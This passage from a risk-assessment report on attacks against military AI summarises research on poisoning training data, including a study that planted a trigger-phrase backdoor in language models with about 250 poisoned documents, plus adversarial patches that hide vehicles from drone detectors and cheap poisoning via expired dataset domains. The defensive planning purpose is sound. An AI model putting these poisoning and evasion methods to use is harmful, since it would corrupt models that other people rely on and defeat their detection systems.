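The ledger should also record the gap between laboratory and field conditions, which mostly lowers an attack's chance of success. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that all six of the most-studied kinds of attack could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information they would seldom have in practice. A planner should therefore be most skeptical of published attacks that need detailed knowledge of the model.

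### The price of poisoning

The best-known price for an attack on AI comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). It found that $60 would buy a year's control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned images. The makers of such datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Some of the domain names in those addresses later expire, and whoever buys them can choose which images the next user downloads.

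Carlini and colleagues bought several web addresses listed in each of ten datasets and counted the visitors, without serving any altered pictures. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had altered 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

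The $60 is therefore the price of access to some images, and a whole attack would cost more. Buying the addresses behind the images in the training experiment would have cost up to $1,000, and neither figure includes the researchers' time. The attacker also can't make a particular developer download the dataset. The 0.25 used earlier for access in attack A may be too low if the drone's contractor trains on a public web collection, but the $60 is irrelevant if the contractor instead trains on footage of vehicles from its own test range.

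Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that somebody had already carried out this attack, which had been possible for years and cost very little, and found none. In one dataset a single address fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no case in LAION-400M, though they inspected only a few thousand of the more than four million sites whose images had changed.

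Access is useful only if the attacker can alter enough data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poisoned text a language model needs. They trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

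Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used. Their attack needed about 600 times fewer. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), published four months before their study, records the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. A ledger should also record the number of documents or images, because a percentage can make an attack on a large model look far harder than it is.

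The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to its job. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but that how feasible this is has been less well studied. This is close to the situation in attack A.

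However, Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves and did not test whether the trigger would survive the safety training that developers normally add afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also worked with text, so 250 is not an estimate of how many altered vehicle images an attacker would need. But if vehicle detectors behave similarly, the contractor can't protect itself just by collecting more images, and engineers who estimate the effect of attack A should ask how many altered images got in.

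### Hiding a vehicle from a drone

The most relevant evidence for attack B is the field test behind RAND's sceptical conclusion about attacks designed to hide objects. RAND's researchers first added patches digitally to stored images, which cut the detection rates of three models to nearly zero. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had complete knowledge of the models, which a real enemy would probably lack, but the patches still stopped working above about 100 feet because the pattern was no longer clear in the image.

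RAND expects that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft usually watch. That size might be practical for a depot but not for a truck. RAND also says that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames look almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

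The 100-foot limit also depends on the camera. A long lens at 10,000 feet may show a vehicle in as much detail as RAND's camera did at 100 feet. An attack drone has to descend below 100 feet anyway to hit its target. RAND's result gives the air force's engineers good reason to lower the 0.2 used earlier for the effect of attack B if their drone films a wide area from high up, but less reason if it zooms in on individual vehicles.

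Keeping the model secret may add less to the effort an attack requires than planners hope. In a small experiment with everyday images, RAND researchers cut a model's accuracy from 73% to 8% when they had an exact copy, and to 18% when they had to guess its design and gather their own training data. RAND warns that results will vary from case to case and recommends that the Department of Defense repeat the experiment on its own models.

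Simple methods can also work better than sophisticated ones. One system that identifies speakers by voice was 82% accurate on clean recordings. A well-known mathematical attack reduced its accuracy to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56% and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison slightly disadvantages the mathematical attack, because its inventors designed it to corrupt transcripts rather than disguise speakers. But an army that only wants to avoid recognition would have little reason to use it.

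### How real attackers and weapon testers get in

The mathematical attacks in most papers use gradients, which are calculations of how to change an input to increase the model's error the most. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for real attackers who had used gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a company whose detector had given uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

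This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-designed gradient attack would have made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, which would have kept the page out of the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

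*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

Conventional hacking of weapons has been much easier than a planner might expect. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reviews tests of American weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers using fairly simple tools found flaws in nearly all of these weapons, serious enough that they could endanger the mission. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Even at $2,000 per person per day, their labour would have cost only $4,000.

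A foreign adversary would usually have to spend more than the testers did. The testers had permission to be there and didn't risk arrest, and the two-person case was probably among the fastest. GAO also describes a system that kept out remote intruders, though not insiders or people close by. But GAO found the tests limited in scope and sophistication, so they probably missed some flaws. The results are also old, since many of these weapons dated from before about 2014, when the Pentagon began to take the problem more seriously.

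For attack B, an enemy could break into the drone's ground station instead of painting patterns. Controlling the station could let them delete a vehicle from the screen without knowing how the model works. RAND similarly argues that an enemy inside the network could launch more destructive attacks than subtle changes to an image. A planner who estimates the cost of only the patterns could therefore test the model thoroughly and still overlook a cheaper way to achieve the same effect.

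### Field tests since 2025

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to replace guesses about battlefield conditions with measurements. According to DARPA, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is particularly interested in how an adversary could combine different kinds of attack. Laboratory papers rarely help with this because they usually test one kind at a time.

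The programme starts with four months of planning, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. In the nine-month phase that follows, red teams repeatedly attack unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises, and DARPA sets baselines for both attackers and defenders. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests of ground and air systems.

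These announcements describe plans and contracts but give no success rates, so planners still have to rely on older tests such as RAND's. The contracts do provide cost figures for the ledger. Kitware's comes to $2 million a year, which suggests that a year of professional work on attack B costs on the order of $2 million. SABER's results would be more useful to planners if DARPA recorded the hours, number of tries and starting access behind each successful attack.

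### From cost to likelihood

The table-top score takes account of cost and the chance of success, but not of what the attacker stands to gain or what else the attacker could do. The payoff model for attack A included both, and the same comparison works for attack B. For each option,

expected net gain = chance of success × gain − cost.

Suppose that hiding its vehicles from the drone is worth $50 million to the hostile army. Attack B costs $2 million, as in the ledger, and has about a 10% chance of success, close to the 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% used earlier. Inflatable decoys cost $0.2 million and have a 50% chance of luring the drone away. The results, in millions of dollars, are

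patterns: 0.10 × 50 − 2 = 3, and

decoys: 0.50 × 50 − 0.2 = 24.8.

The patterns are feasible and worth more than they cost, but an army that could choose only one option would choose the decoys. Making the patterns cheaper wouldn't change this, because even free patterns would be worth only $5 million, less than the decoys. The army would prefer the patterns only if their chance of success rose above 54%, or if the decoys' chance fell below 6.4%. An air force that learns to recognise decoys could therefore lead the army to use the patterns instead (attack B).

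But an army can often use both methods. If they succeed or fail independently, the patterns help only when the decoys fail. Adding the patterns then has a net value of 0.10 × 0.50 × 50 − 2 = $0.5 million, so they are barely worthwhile.

An analyst can turn this into an attempt probability as for attack A. Suppose the army might put the patterns' chance of success at 5% (with probability 0.7), 20% (0.2) or 45% (0.1), which still averages 12%. It might put the decoys' chance at 50% (with probability 0.6), 25% (0.3) or 5% (0.1).

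| Attack B in a war | Army must choose one | Army can do both |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt probability | 6% | 37% |
| Chance that B is attempted and succeeds | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The second row assumes that the army judges its chances correctly. Earlier, attack B had a 50% chance of being attempted in a war and a 6% chance of succeeding, against 3% for attack A. Now B ranks below A if the army has to choose one, and above A if it can do both. Decoys need a workshop and patterns need machine-learning engineers, so the two attacks hardly compete for people. The second column is therefore probably more realistic. An intelligence analyst may be able to find out whether the same unit would carry out both attacks.

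The gain is the hardest number to defend. If hiding the vehicles were worth less than $20 million, patterns with a 10% chance of success would not repay their cost even if the army had no other option.

### Why costs go out of date

Defenders can make an attack more expensive. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, six adopted checks that reveal whether an image has changed, which made the $60 attack harder against those datasets. But three large datasets released later came without such checks, which gave attackers new potential targets.

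Retraining can also make an attack ineffective. RAND simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's score from 57 to 32. Retraining the detector on such images raised the score to 56. If a pattern stops working a week after its discovery, the attacker has only that week to recover the cost of the attack, so an attacker who expects the defender to notice has less to gain.

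New research usually reduces what an attacker needs. RAND's mathematical attack on voice systems required full knowledge of the model and did not work over the air. During the project, other researchers published an attack that required no inside knowledge and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. Those tests took place in a quiet laboratory, however, and RAND expected noise to spoil many such attacks in practice.

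Automation reduces the cost of labour, which makes up half the cost of attack B. The AI agents used against MONAI Label show that this is already happening in ordinary intrusions. Suppose software did nine-tenths of the engineers' work on the patterns, cutting the total cost from $2 million to $1.1 million. If the army had to choose between patterns and decoys, the attempt probability would stay at 6%, because decoys would still be the better option in the same cases. If it could do both, adding patterns would be worthwhile under every belief in the example, and the attempt probability would rise from 37% to 100%.

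No real army is that predictable, but the jump shows how a gradual fall in cost can have a sudden effect. Planners should date every line of the ledger, recalculate when a new tool or defence appears, and work out in advance the cost at which their ranking would change. For an army that can do both, a pattern with a 10% chance of success stops being worthwhile once it costs more than $2.5 million, so the $2 million estimate leaves little room for error.

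### Cheap attacks and familiar ones

People disagree about how much a low price should raise the estimated probability of an attempt. One view is that somebody will eventually use any attack that is cheap enough, as militants did when they watched Predator video with a $26 program. If an attack costs $60, a planner can rule out few adversaries for lack of money.

The other view is that attackers stay with methods they know. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and the Defense Science Board found that even the most capable states begin with the simplest method that will work. The unused opportunity to poison LAION-400M also fits this view.

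Part of the disagreement comes from incomplete cost estimates. The $60 attack is cheap for researchers who already know how to train an image model. An intelligence service that has never trained one would have to hire people, practise and convince a sceptical superior, while its phishing team could start right away. Familiar methods are often cheaper once the expense of this preparation is included. The militants' program, by contrast, required almost no skill.

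The evidence currently favours the second view, though it comes mostly from civilian systems and from attacks that defenders could recognise. Planners should therefore give a cheap but unfamiliar attack a lower attempt probability than its cost alone would suggest. They should raise that probability if somebody releases a tool that automates the skilled work, or if a new defence blocks the familiar method. Either could happen within months, well before any record of attacks would reflect it.

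### Cost estimates and the four tests

Cost estimates are easy to trace when they come from a published experiment, because a reader can look up the price of a web address or count the poisoned documents. The estimates for labour and exposure are usually somebody's judgment, but with a ledger the reader can at least see which entries are judgments.

Other teams can check whether a demonstrated attack works by repeating it. RAND reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some of the original results were cherry-picked. Only half of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed came with public code, which makes such checks harder. There is no record of how accurately an attack's cost predicts attempts to use it. A programme could start one by using the costs of attacks on civilian AI to predict which ones criminals will adopt within a year, then checking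 the predictions against what happened.

Two assessors with the same papers should agree on what an experiment cost and how often it succeeded, but they could easily disagree about the gain and the attacker's other options. In the example, the attempt probability was 6% or 37% depending only on whether the army could do both, so assessors have to settle that before they compare their numbers.

As with the payoff model, a planner can compare the options again after each new defence, but the comparison covers only the options on the list. If the planner leaves out an intrusion into the ground station, the calculation will never predict that an army will try one after its patterns fail.

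## Combining the evidence and choosing what to test

The planner of the notional drone programme now has a panel's answers, some intelligence, a count of past intrusions and a price for each attack. The planner should first decide which quantity each source helps to estimate, because they don't all measure the same thing and averaging them would be a mistake.

| Quantity | Best evidence | What to watch for |
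|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Intelligence on intent, past campaigns | Counts of intrusions usually cover access as well |
| Access | Red-team trials, the cost of getting in | Testers may start with access that an enemy would have to obtain |
| Effect | Experiments on a copy of the model, the cost of a working attack | The attack may work less well in the field |
| Any gap | The expert panel | Experts may already have used the other evidence |

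Cost also bears on the attempt, but only through a comparison with the attacker's other options.

When experts and tests address the same quantity, the planner needs a rule for how far a test result should move the estimate. One way is to treat the experts' opinion as a number of imaginary trials. The panel put access for attack A at 0.25, with a range of 0.10 to 0.50. Someone who had seen 3 successes in 12 trials would hold roughly that view. If a red team then tries 20 different ways of getting altered images into the training set, and 2 work, the planner adds the counts:

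(3 + 2) / (12 + 20) = 16%.

If 5 of the 20 trials had succeeded, the estimate would stay at 25% and its 90% range would narrow to about 14–38%. If the testers started with a password that an enemy would have to steal, the planner might count their 20 trials as only 10. Twenty repetitions of one trick should count as little more than one trial.

### Updating the attempt probability

Pooling the panel's estimates with the geometric mean of odds gave a 13% probability that the hostile state will attempt attack A. Suppose the planner then receives an intelligence report that a recruiter from that state has approached someone who labels the contractor's images. To update the 13%, the planner needs the report's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving the report if the state is going to attempt attack A, divided by the probability of receiving it if the state isn't.

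An analyst might estimate a 27% chance of a true report of this kind if the state is planning the attack, and a 3% chance if it isn't, since the state might approach the same person to steal design files. That gives a ratio of 9. But sources make mistakes and sometimes invent things, so the analyst adds a 9% chance of a false report in either case. The ratio then falls to (27 + 9)/(3 + 9) = 3.

The planner converts 13% to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back:

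0.13/0.87 ≈ 0.149, 0.149 × 3 ≈ 0.448, and 0.448/1.448 ≈ 31%.

The ratio is itself a judgment. A ratio of 2 would give an estimate of 23%, and a ratio of 5 would give 43%. The most common mistake is to ask only whether a report fits an attack, without asking how likely the report would be otherwise. News that the state has hired machine-learning engineers fits attack A, but the state would probably hire them anyway, so the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should hardly change.

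The absence of such a report is also evidence. By the analyst's estimates, the chance of receiving none is 64% if the state is planning the attack and 88% if it isn't, so receiving none would have lowered the probability of an attempt from 13% to about 10%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A week later, an allied agency reports the same approach. If the two agencies learned of it independently, the planner should multiply the odds by 3 again, which raises the attempt probability from 31% to 57%. If both spoke to the same source, the probability should stay at 31%, because the second report was just as likely to follow the first whether or not the state is planning an attack. Multiplying again in that case would give the same 57% as one report from a source who never made a mistake.

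For each new item, the planner should therefore estimate how much more probable that item is if an attack will be attempted than if it won't, given everything already counted. If the second agency had partly separate information, for instance, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability of an attempt to 40%.

The planner can also count evidence twice if a panel member already knew of it when answering. Suppose the expert who answered 60% had already heard about the recruiter. Without that answer, the pooled figure is 8%, and the report raises it to 20% instead of 31%. To catch this, the planner needs a list of the original source of every item, which may not be the agency that sent it.

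### The revised estimate for attack A

Keeping access at 0.25 and effect at 0.40, the chance that attack A is attempted and succeeds is now

0.31 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 3.1%,

about twice the earlier 1.5%. For the range, the planner applies the likelihood ratio to both ends of the attempt range, which moves from 5–40% to about 14–67%. Combining this with the ranges for access and effect as before, with unrelated errors, gives a 90% range for A of about 0.7% to 8%.

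The count of supply-chain intrusions gave a much lower chance of success, 0.13% before rounding. Updating the attempt probability behind that figure to account for the recruiter report would raise the figure to about 0.4%.

The planner should report 3.1% as the main estimate, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. The top of the range comes from the panel, and the bottom comes from the count with the recruiter report disregarded. This is no longer a 90% interval, because nobody has estimated the probability that the count is the better guide. Averaging the panel's figure and the count's would hide why they differ.

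### Which input would change the ranking

A Monte Carlo simulation can compare the two attacks using all the ranges at once. In each run, the computer draws a value from each range and records which attack is more likely. Any input that affects both attacks, such as the chance of war, must have the same value for both within a run. If the same expert supplied two inputs, the computer should draw them so that they tend to be high or low together.

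Suppose B's overall probability has a 90% range of 0.06% to 1.4%. With the panel-based range for A, A's probability is higher than B's in about 96% of runs.

The simulation can also show where the uncertainty comes from. After the recruiter report, the attempt and access probabilities each contribute about 40% of the variance in A (on a logarithmic scale), and effect contributes the rest. Bryant suggests using scarce test resources on the parts of an attack tree with high probabilities or high uncertainty. That is a sensible start, but narrowing an uncertain input is of little use if no plausible value would change the decision. For each uncertain input, the planner should find the value that would reverse the ranking, with everything else held fixed, and check whether it lies within that input's range.

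| Input to attack A | Range | A ranks below B if the input is under |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 14–67% | 3% |
| Access | 10–50% | 2.4% |
| Effect | 20–60% | 3.9% |

None of the three can plausibly change the overall ranking, but using the count instead of the panel can, because the count's estimate of 0.13% is below B's 0.3%. The two rankings would agree if more than 23% of intruders would alter training data, rather than the assumed 10%. Finding out what past intruders looked for is therefore more useful for the overall ranking than another month of red-team trials.

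The wartime ranking is much closer. If an attempt at A is again twice as likely when war follows, the panel's estimate becomes 26%, and the recruiter report raises it to 51%. A then has a 5.1% chance of success, compared with 6% for B. B falls below A if the patterns' chance of working drops from 0.20 to under 0.17, and RAND's field test suggests it may well drop that far if the drone films from high up. Engineers could cheaply estimate that chance more precisely by adding patterns to recorded video.

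### Break-even probabilities

A decision often needs less precision than a ranking. Suppose a successful attack A would cost the air force $60 million, and a $400,000 red-team test, with the repairs it leads to, would prevent it half the time. The break-even probability is the likelihood above which the test is worth its cost:

$400,000 / (0.5 × $60,000,000) ≈ 1.3%.

The main estimate of 3.1% is well above the 1.3% threshold, and the test would save an expected $930,000. But the range of 0.1% to 8% extends below the threshold, so a planner who trusts the count of intrusions more than the panel would reject the test.

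If a $40,000 check, such as an automated comparison of the contractor's images with the originals, gave the air force the same protection, the break-even probability would be 0.13%. That is at the very bottom of the range, so the check would be worth buying on almost any estimate, and the planner would not need a more precise one. But a cheaper check may catch less. If it prevented only one successful attack in twenty, its break-even probability would also be 1.3%.

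More information could be worth paying for before deciding on the $400,000 test. If the planner thinks the panel and the count are equally likely to be right, running the test has an expected net benefit of about $84,000. If the planner could first learn which was right, and skip the test if the count was, the expected benefit would rise to about $265,000. The planner could therefore justify paying up to about $180,000 for a review of past intrusions that established which was right, and somewhat less for one that only reduced the uncertainty.

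The same calculation can show how effective a defence must be to cover its cost. Willis and LaTourrette (2008) did this in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis* for a proposed rule on travel documents at US land borders. They estimated the yearly loss from terrorism with a commercial model, then calculated the "critical risk reduction", the reduction in risk at which the rule's benefits would equal its cost. For the drone, at 3.1%, the $400,000 test has to prevent about 22% of successful attacks to cover its cost. At the 0.13% from the count, even a perfect test would cost more than it saved.

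Planners often can't put a dollar value on a failed mission. Bryant's expected mission loss doesn't require one, because it multiplies the probability by the share of mission capability lost. A 10% chance of losing half the capability is an expected loss of 5%. Planners can compare attacks this way, but they still have to decide how much mission capability is worth $400,000.

### Leaving out the attempt

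A planner who distrusts every estimate of intent can assume that each attack will happen and rank attacks by their chance of success and the harm they would do. The Department of War takes a similar approach when it advises opposing forces to propose "adversary-agnostic" attacks. Attack A has a 0.25 × 0.40 = 10% chance of success if attempted, and attack B has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance. If a success of either would cost the defender $60 million, the planner ranks B first.

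This removes the number that is hardest to defend, and a red team can check the rest. But it amounts to assuming that the enemy is equally likely to try every attack. B ranks above A here even though the army would use patterns only in a war. Like the table-top score, the method is a poor way to divide test time, unless the planner has no evidence about intent.

### A design basis threat

Nuclear security has a similar shortage of incidents. Many nuclear sites protect against a design basis threat, a written description of the adversaries a facility must be able to defeat, including their numbers, skills, tools and inside help. In 2021 guidance, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended that states consider using one for the most dangerous material and facilities. It also suggested considering one for lesser targets when a highly capable adversary's intentions are unknown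 or the data are too thin, as is the case with military AI.

The responsible authority first screens a national threat assessment for adversaries with the motive, intention or capability to do serious harm. It then groups these adversaries into types, adjusts the types for policy reasons such as cost and caution, and tailors them to the facility. It consults those affected before settling the final text.

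Some of the IAEA's advice on screening would also help a weapons programme. The authority shouldn't drop an adversary on the grounds that existing defences would stop it, since the operator might later remove those defences. It should be wary of dropping a highly capable adversary merely because that adversary seems to lack a motive. It should also describe an adversary whose attributes could realistically occur together, instead of combining the worst features of several adversaries.

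For attack A, the design basis might be a foreign intelligence service with one recruited labeller, an approximate copy of the model and the ability to alter 500 images. The contractor would have to show that its screening defeats this adversary. A service that could replace the whole training set would be beyond the design basis. The air force would have to plan for that adversary, much as the state takes responsibility for the most capable adversaries at a nuclear site.

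The main advantage of a design basis threat is that it sets a clear standard, which the contractor either meets or fails. But it doesn't rank the attacks within it, so a programme that can't test them all still has to choose. It also still involves judgements of likelihood, because an authority that excludes an adversary for lack of intent has judged that adversary unlikely to attack. The IAEA also allows the authority to assume lower capabilities on grounds of cost, so the final text partly reflects what protection the operator can afford.

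According to the National Academies, the US Energy Department was using a design basis threat to secure its nuclear weapons complex when Congress directed it to seek advice on probabilistic risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against the probabilistic method because there was no comprehensive basis for defining an adversary's strategies or their probabilities of success. It also recommended a broader range of attack scenarios than the existing ones, devised with more imagination and from the adversary's point of view.

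This is a serious objection to the 31%, which nobody can check. It is weaker for access and effect, because a red team can attack the contractor's screening twenty times and count the successes. The Council also kept some techniques associated with probabilistic assessment to understand vulnerabilities. A planner can accept the Council's conclusion and still use a break-even probability, which only requires judging whether the likelihood is above or below 1.3%.

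### Robust decisions

Robust decision methods, which Brown and Cox recommend, help a planner find a plan with tolerable results across the possible cases without estimating how probable each case is. In one version, minimax regret, the planner compares each plan's result in each case with the result of the best plan for that case. The difference is the plan's regret in that case, and the planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

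Suppose the air force has money for one full test. It could spend all the money on poisoning or all of it on patterns and prevent half of the successful attacks of that kind, or split the money and prevent 35% of each kind. In the first case, the panel is right about A and there is no war; in the second, the count is right and there is a war. Each successful attack again costs $60 million. The table gives the expected savings in each case, in millions of dollars.

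| Plan | Panel right, no war | Count right, war | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for poisoning | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1.76 |
| Test for patterns | 0 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Split the test | 0.65 | 1.29 | 0.51 |

Splitting the test has the smallest maximum regret, so a planner can recommend it without deciding how likely war is or whether to rely on the panel or the count.

Splitting gives up some expected benefit. If the first case has a 95% chance and the second 5%, testing only for poisoning saves about $890,000 on average and splitting saves about $680,000. The $210,000 difference is in effect an insurance premium. The result also depends heavily on which cases are included, since somebody who wants to test for patterns can add a case in which patterns do enormous damage. Robust methods are most useful when experts disagree too widely for their estimates to be averaged, but everyone can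 agree on a short list of cases.

### How risk matrices misrank

The programme will probably have to present its results on a five-by-five risk matrix, whatever method the planner uses. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices can rate smaller risks above larger ones, and that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

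Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Let likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, and let risk be their product. All the points with a given risk n lie on the curve

likelihood = n / impact,

which slopes downwards. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve has to cut through cells. Suppose a red (high-risk) cell shares an edge with a green (low-risk) one. The curve through the middle of that edge enters both cells. Points just above the curve in the green cell then have a higher risk than points just below it in the red cell, so the colours are wrong for some pairs.

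The designer has to keep red and green cells apart to guarantee that every red risk exceeds every green one. The bottom row and left column can't contain red cells either, because every cell there includes points with almost no risk. Cox adds two more requirements. A steadily growing risk must pass through an intermediate colour between green and red, and risks of equal size should share a colour as far as the grid allows, at least at the extremes. He proves that a matrix can meet all three requirements only if the whole bottom row and left column are green.

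If the five rows each cover 20 percentage points of likelihood, the drone's attack A at 3.1% and attack B at 0.3% are both in the bottom row. Both therefore have to be green regardless of how much harm they would do, even though A is about ten times as likely as B.

Risk matrices do worst when likely events tend to be mild and severe events tend to be rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates an example from Cox in which likelihood and impact always add up to the same total. Suppose the total is 0.75 and a two-by-two matrix divides both axes at 0.5. An attack with likelihood 0.65 and impact 0.10 is high on one axis, so it rates as medium, but its risk (likelihood times impact) is 0.065. An attack with likelihood 0.45 and impact 0.30 is low on both, so it rates as low, but its risk is 0.135. In this example, every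 medium attack has a smaller risk than every low one, so a planner would do better choosing between them at random. Attacks on military systems may well follow a similar pattern, since enemies can repeat simple nuisance attacks far more often than elaborate sabotage.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infection risks from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still put the observed risks in the right order by colour, but the largest risk in its lowest category was 1,000 times the smallest. Misranking appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical risks generated from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that organisations should keep matrices but use them "to inform, but not drive" decisions. Twelve risks, none rated above medium,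 are a weak test. The result is some evidence that misranking may be uncommon, but weaker evidence that it is harmless.

The practical case for matrices is that they are quick to fill in and easy to discuss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 critique, acknowledges that people praise them most when there is little or no data. But *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants, in which matrices did not always communicate risks better than plain text. People understood the matrices better when the axis labels grew in the same way as the quantities, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

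Planners can keep the matrix as a display and use the probabilities behind it to choose tests. The UK's National Risk Register uses likelihood bands that suit rare attacks much better than bands of equal width: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. With these bands, attack A's main estimate is one band above attack B's. Attack A's range of 0.1% to 8% covers four of the five bands, so the planner should draw it as a bar across all four to show a commander how uncertain the estimate is.

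### The record for a reviewer

A reviewer should be able to redo the estimate a year later without consulting the people who made it. For attack A, a one-page record is enough.

| Entry | Attack A |
|---|---|
| Event statement | Within the 24 months before service, the hostile state or someone working for it alters the contractor's training images, and the model that enters service misses at least half of the marked vehicles it would otherwise detect. War not assumed. |
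| Estimate and range | 3.1%, range 0.1% to 8% |
| Parts | Attempt 31%, access 25%, effect 40% |
| Sources | Panel of five, one report of a recruiter (likelihood ratio 3), count of supply-chain intrusions. A second report came from the same source and did not count. |
| Dissent | One expert put the attempt at 2% before the report. The count of intrusions implies 0.13%. |
| Decision | Buy the $40,000 check now. Review past intrusions before paying for the $400,000 test. |
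| Expiry | Six months for the attempt. Access and effect expire when the contractor changes its screening or the model. |
| Triggers for revision | Another approach to the contractor's staff, a public tool for poisoning image models, a leak of the training data, or a red-team result outside the range |

A record of dissent should include the expert's reasons, because later evidence may show that the minority was right. Putting an expiry date on each judgment stops a programme from using a two-year-old judgment about a government that has since changed. The IAEA asks authorities to document why they excluded an adversary and to reconsider if new information affects those reasons. A test planner should do the same for every attack the programme decides not to test.

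### When the estimate changes the adversary's choice

The record should also state which defences the estimate assumes, because the hostile state may react once the air force acts on the estimate. Suppose the air force tests for poisoning, the state notices, and its army puts more effort into patterns. As in the earlier example, the chance of attack B in a war then rises from 6% to 8.4%. With a 5% chance of war, the extra expected loss is 0.05 × 0.024 × $60 million = $72,000, which is small next to the $930,000 the test saves. If war were certain, the extra loss would be $1.44 million, nearly as much as the $1.53 million the test would then save.

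Publishing the ranking could be worse, because it would show the enemy which attacks the air force has decided not to test. The IAEA advises treating a design basis threat as sensitive information for much the same reason. In the payoff model for attack A, however, announcing a defence can deter an attack that a secret defence would only sometimes stop. The air force could therefore announce that it screens all training images but keep the ranking and the list of untested attacks secret.

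A successful deterrent also makes the estimate harder to score. If the air force announces its screening and no attempt follows, the 31% may have been too high, or it may have been right until the announcement. Before any announcement, the planner should write down a second estimate of the probability of an attempt, assuming the air force announces its screening. Analysts can then score whichever forecast matches what the air force did.

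## How frontier AI risk is estimated without a record of harm

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also have to judge the risk of harms that have rarely or never happened. They need to know whether a new model could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, but they have no data on AI-assisted epidemics. Like test planners, they and their outside assessors use expert panels, descriptions of likely attackers, past attacks, and experiments that measure what an attack requires.

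The two fields estimate somewhat different things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that threat modelling in cybersecurity means identifying threats to a system, but in frontier AI it can mean identifying threats the system poses to society. A test planner estimates the chance that somebody attacks the drone's model, whereas a frontier assessor usually estimates how much more damage somebody could do with a model's help, an increase known as uplift.

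### From a test score to expected damage

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on uplift comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, express the yearly harm from one kind of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The first two factors replace the attempt probability used for the drone. Criminals attack so often that it makes sense to count their attempts, whereas a hostile state might try attack A once or never. Analysts estimate all four factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI, then again for attackers with a model of a given capability. The four factors are multiplied, so modest increases compound. If a model raised each factor by 30%, expected harm would rise by a factor of 1.3⁴, or almost 2.9.

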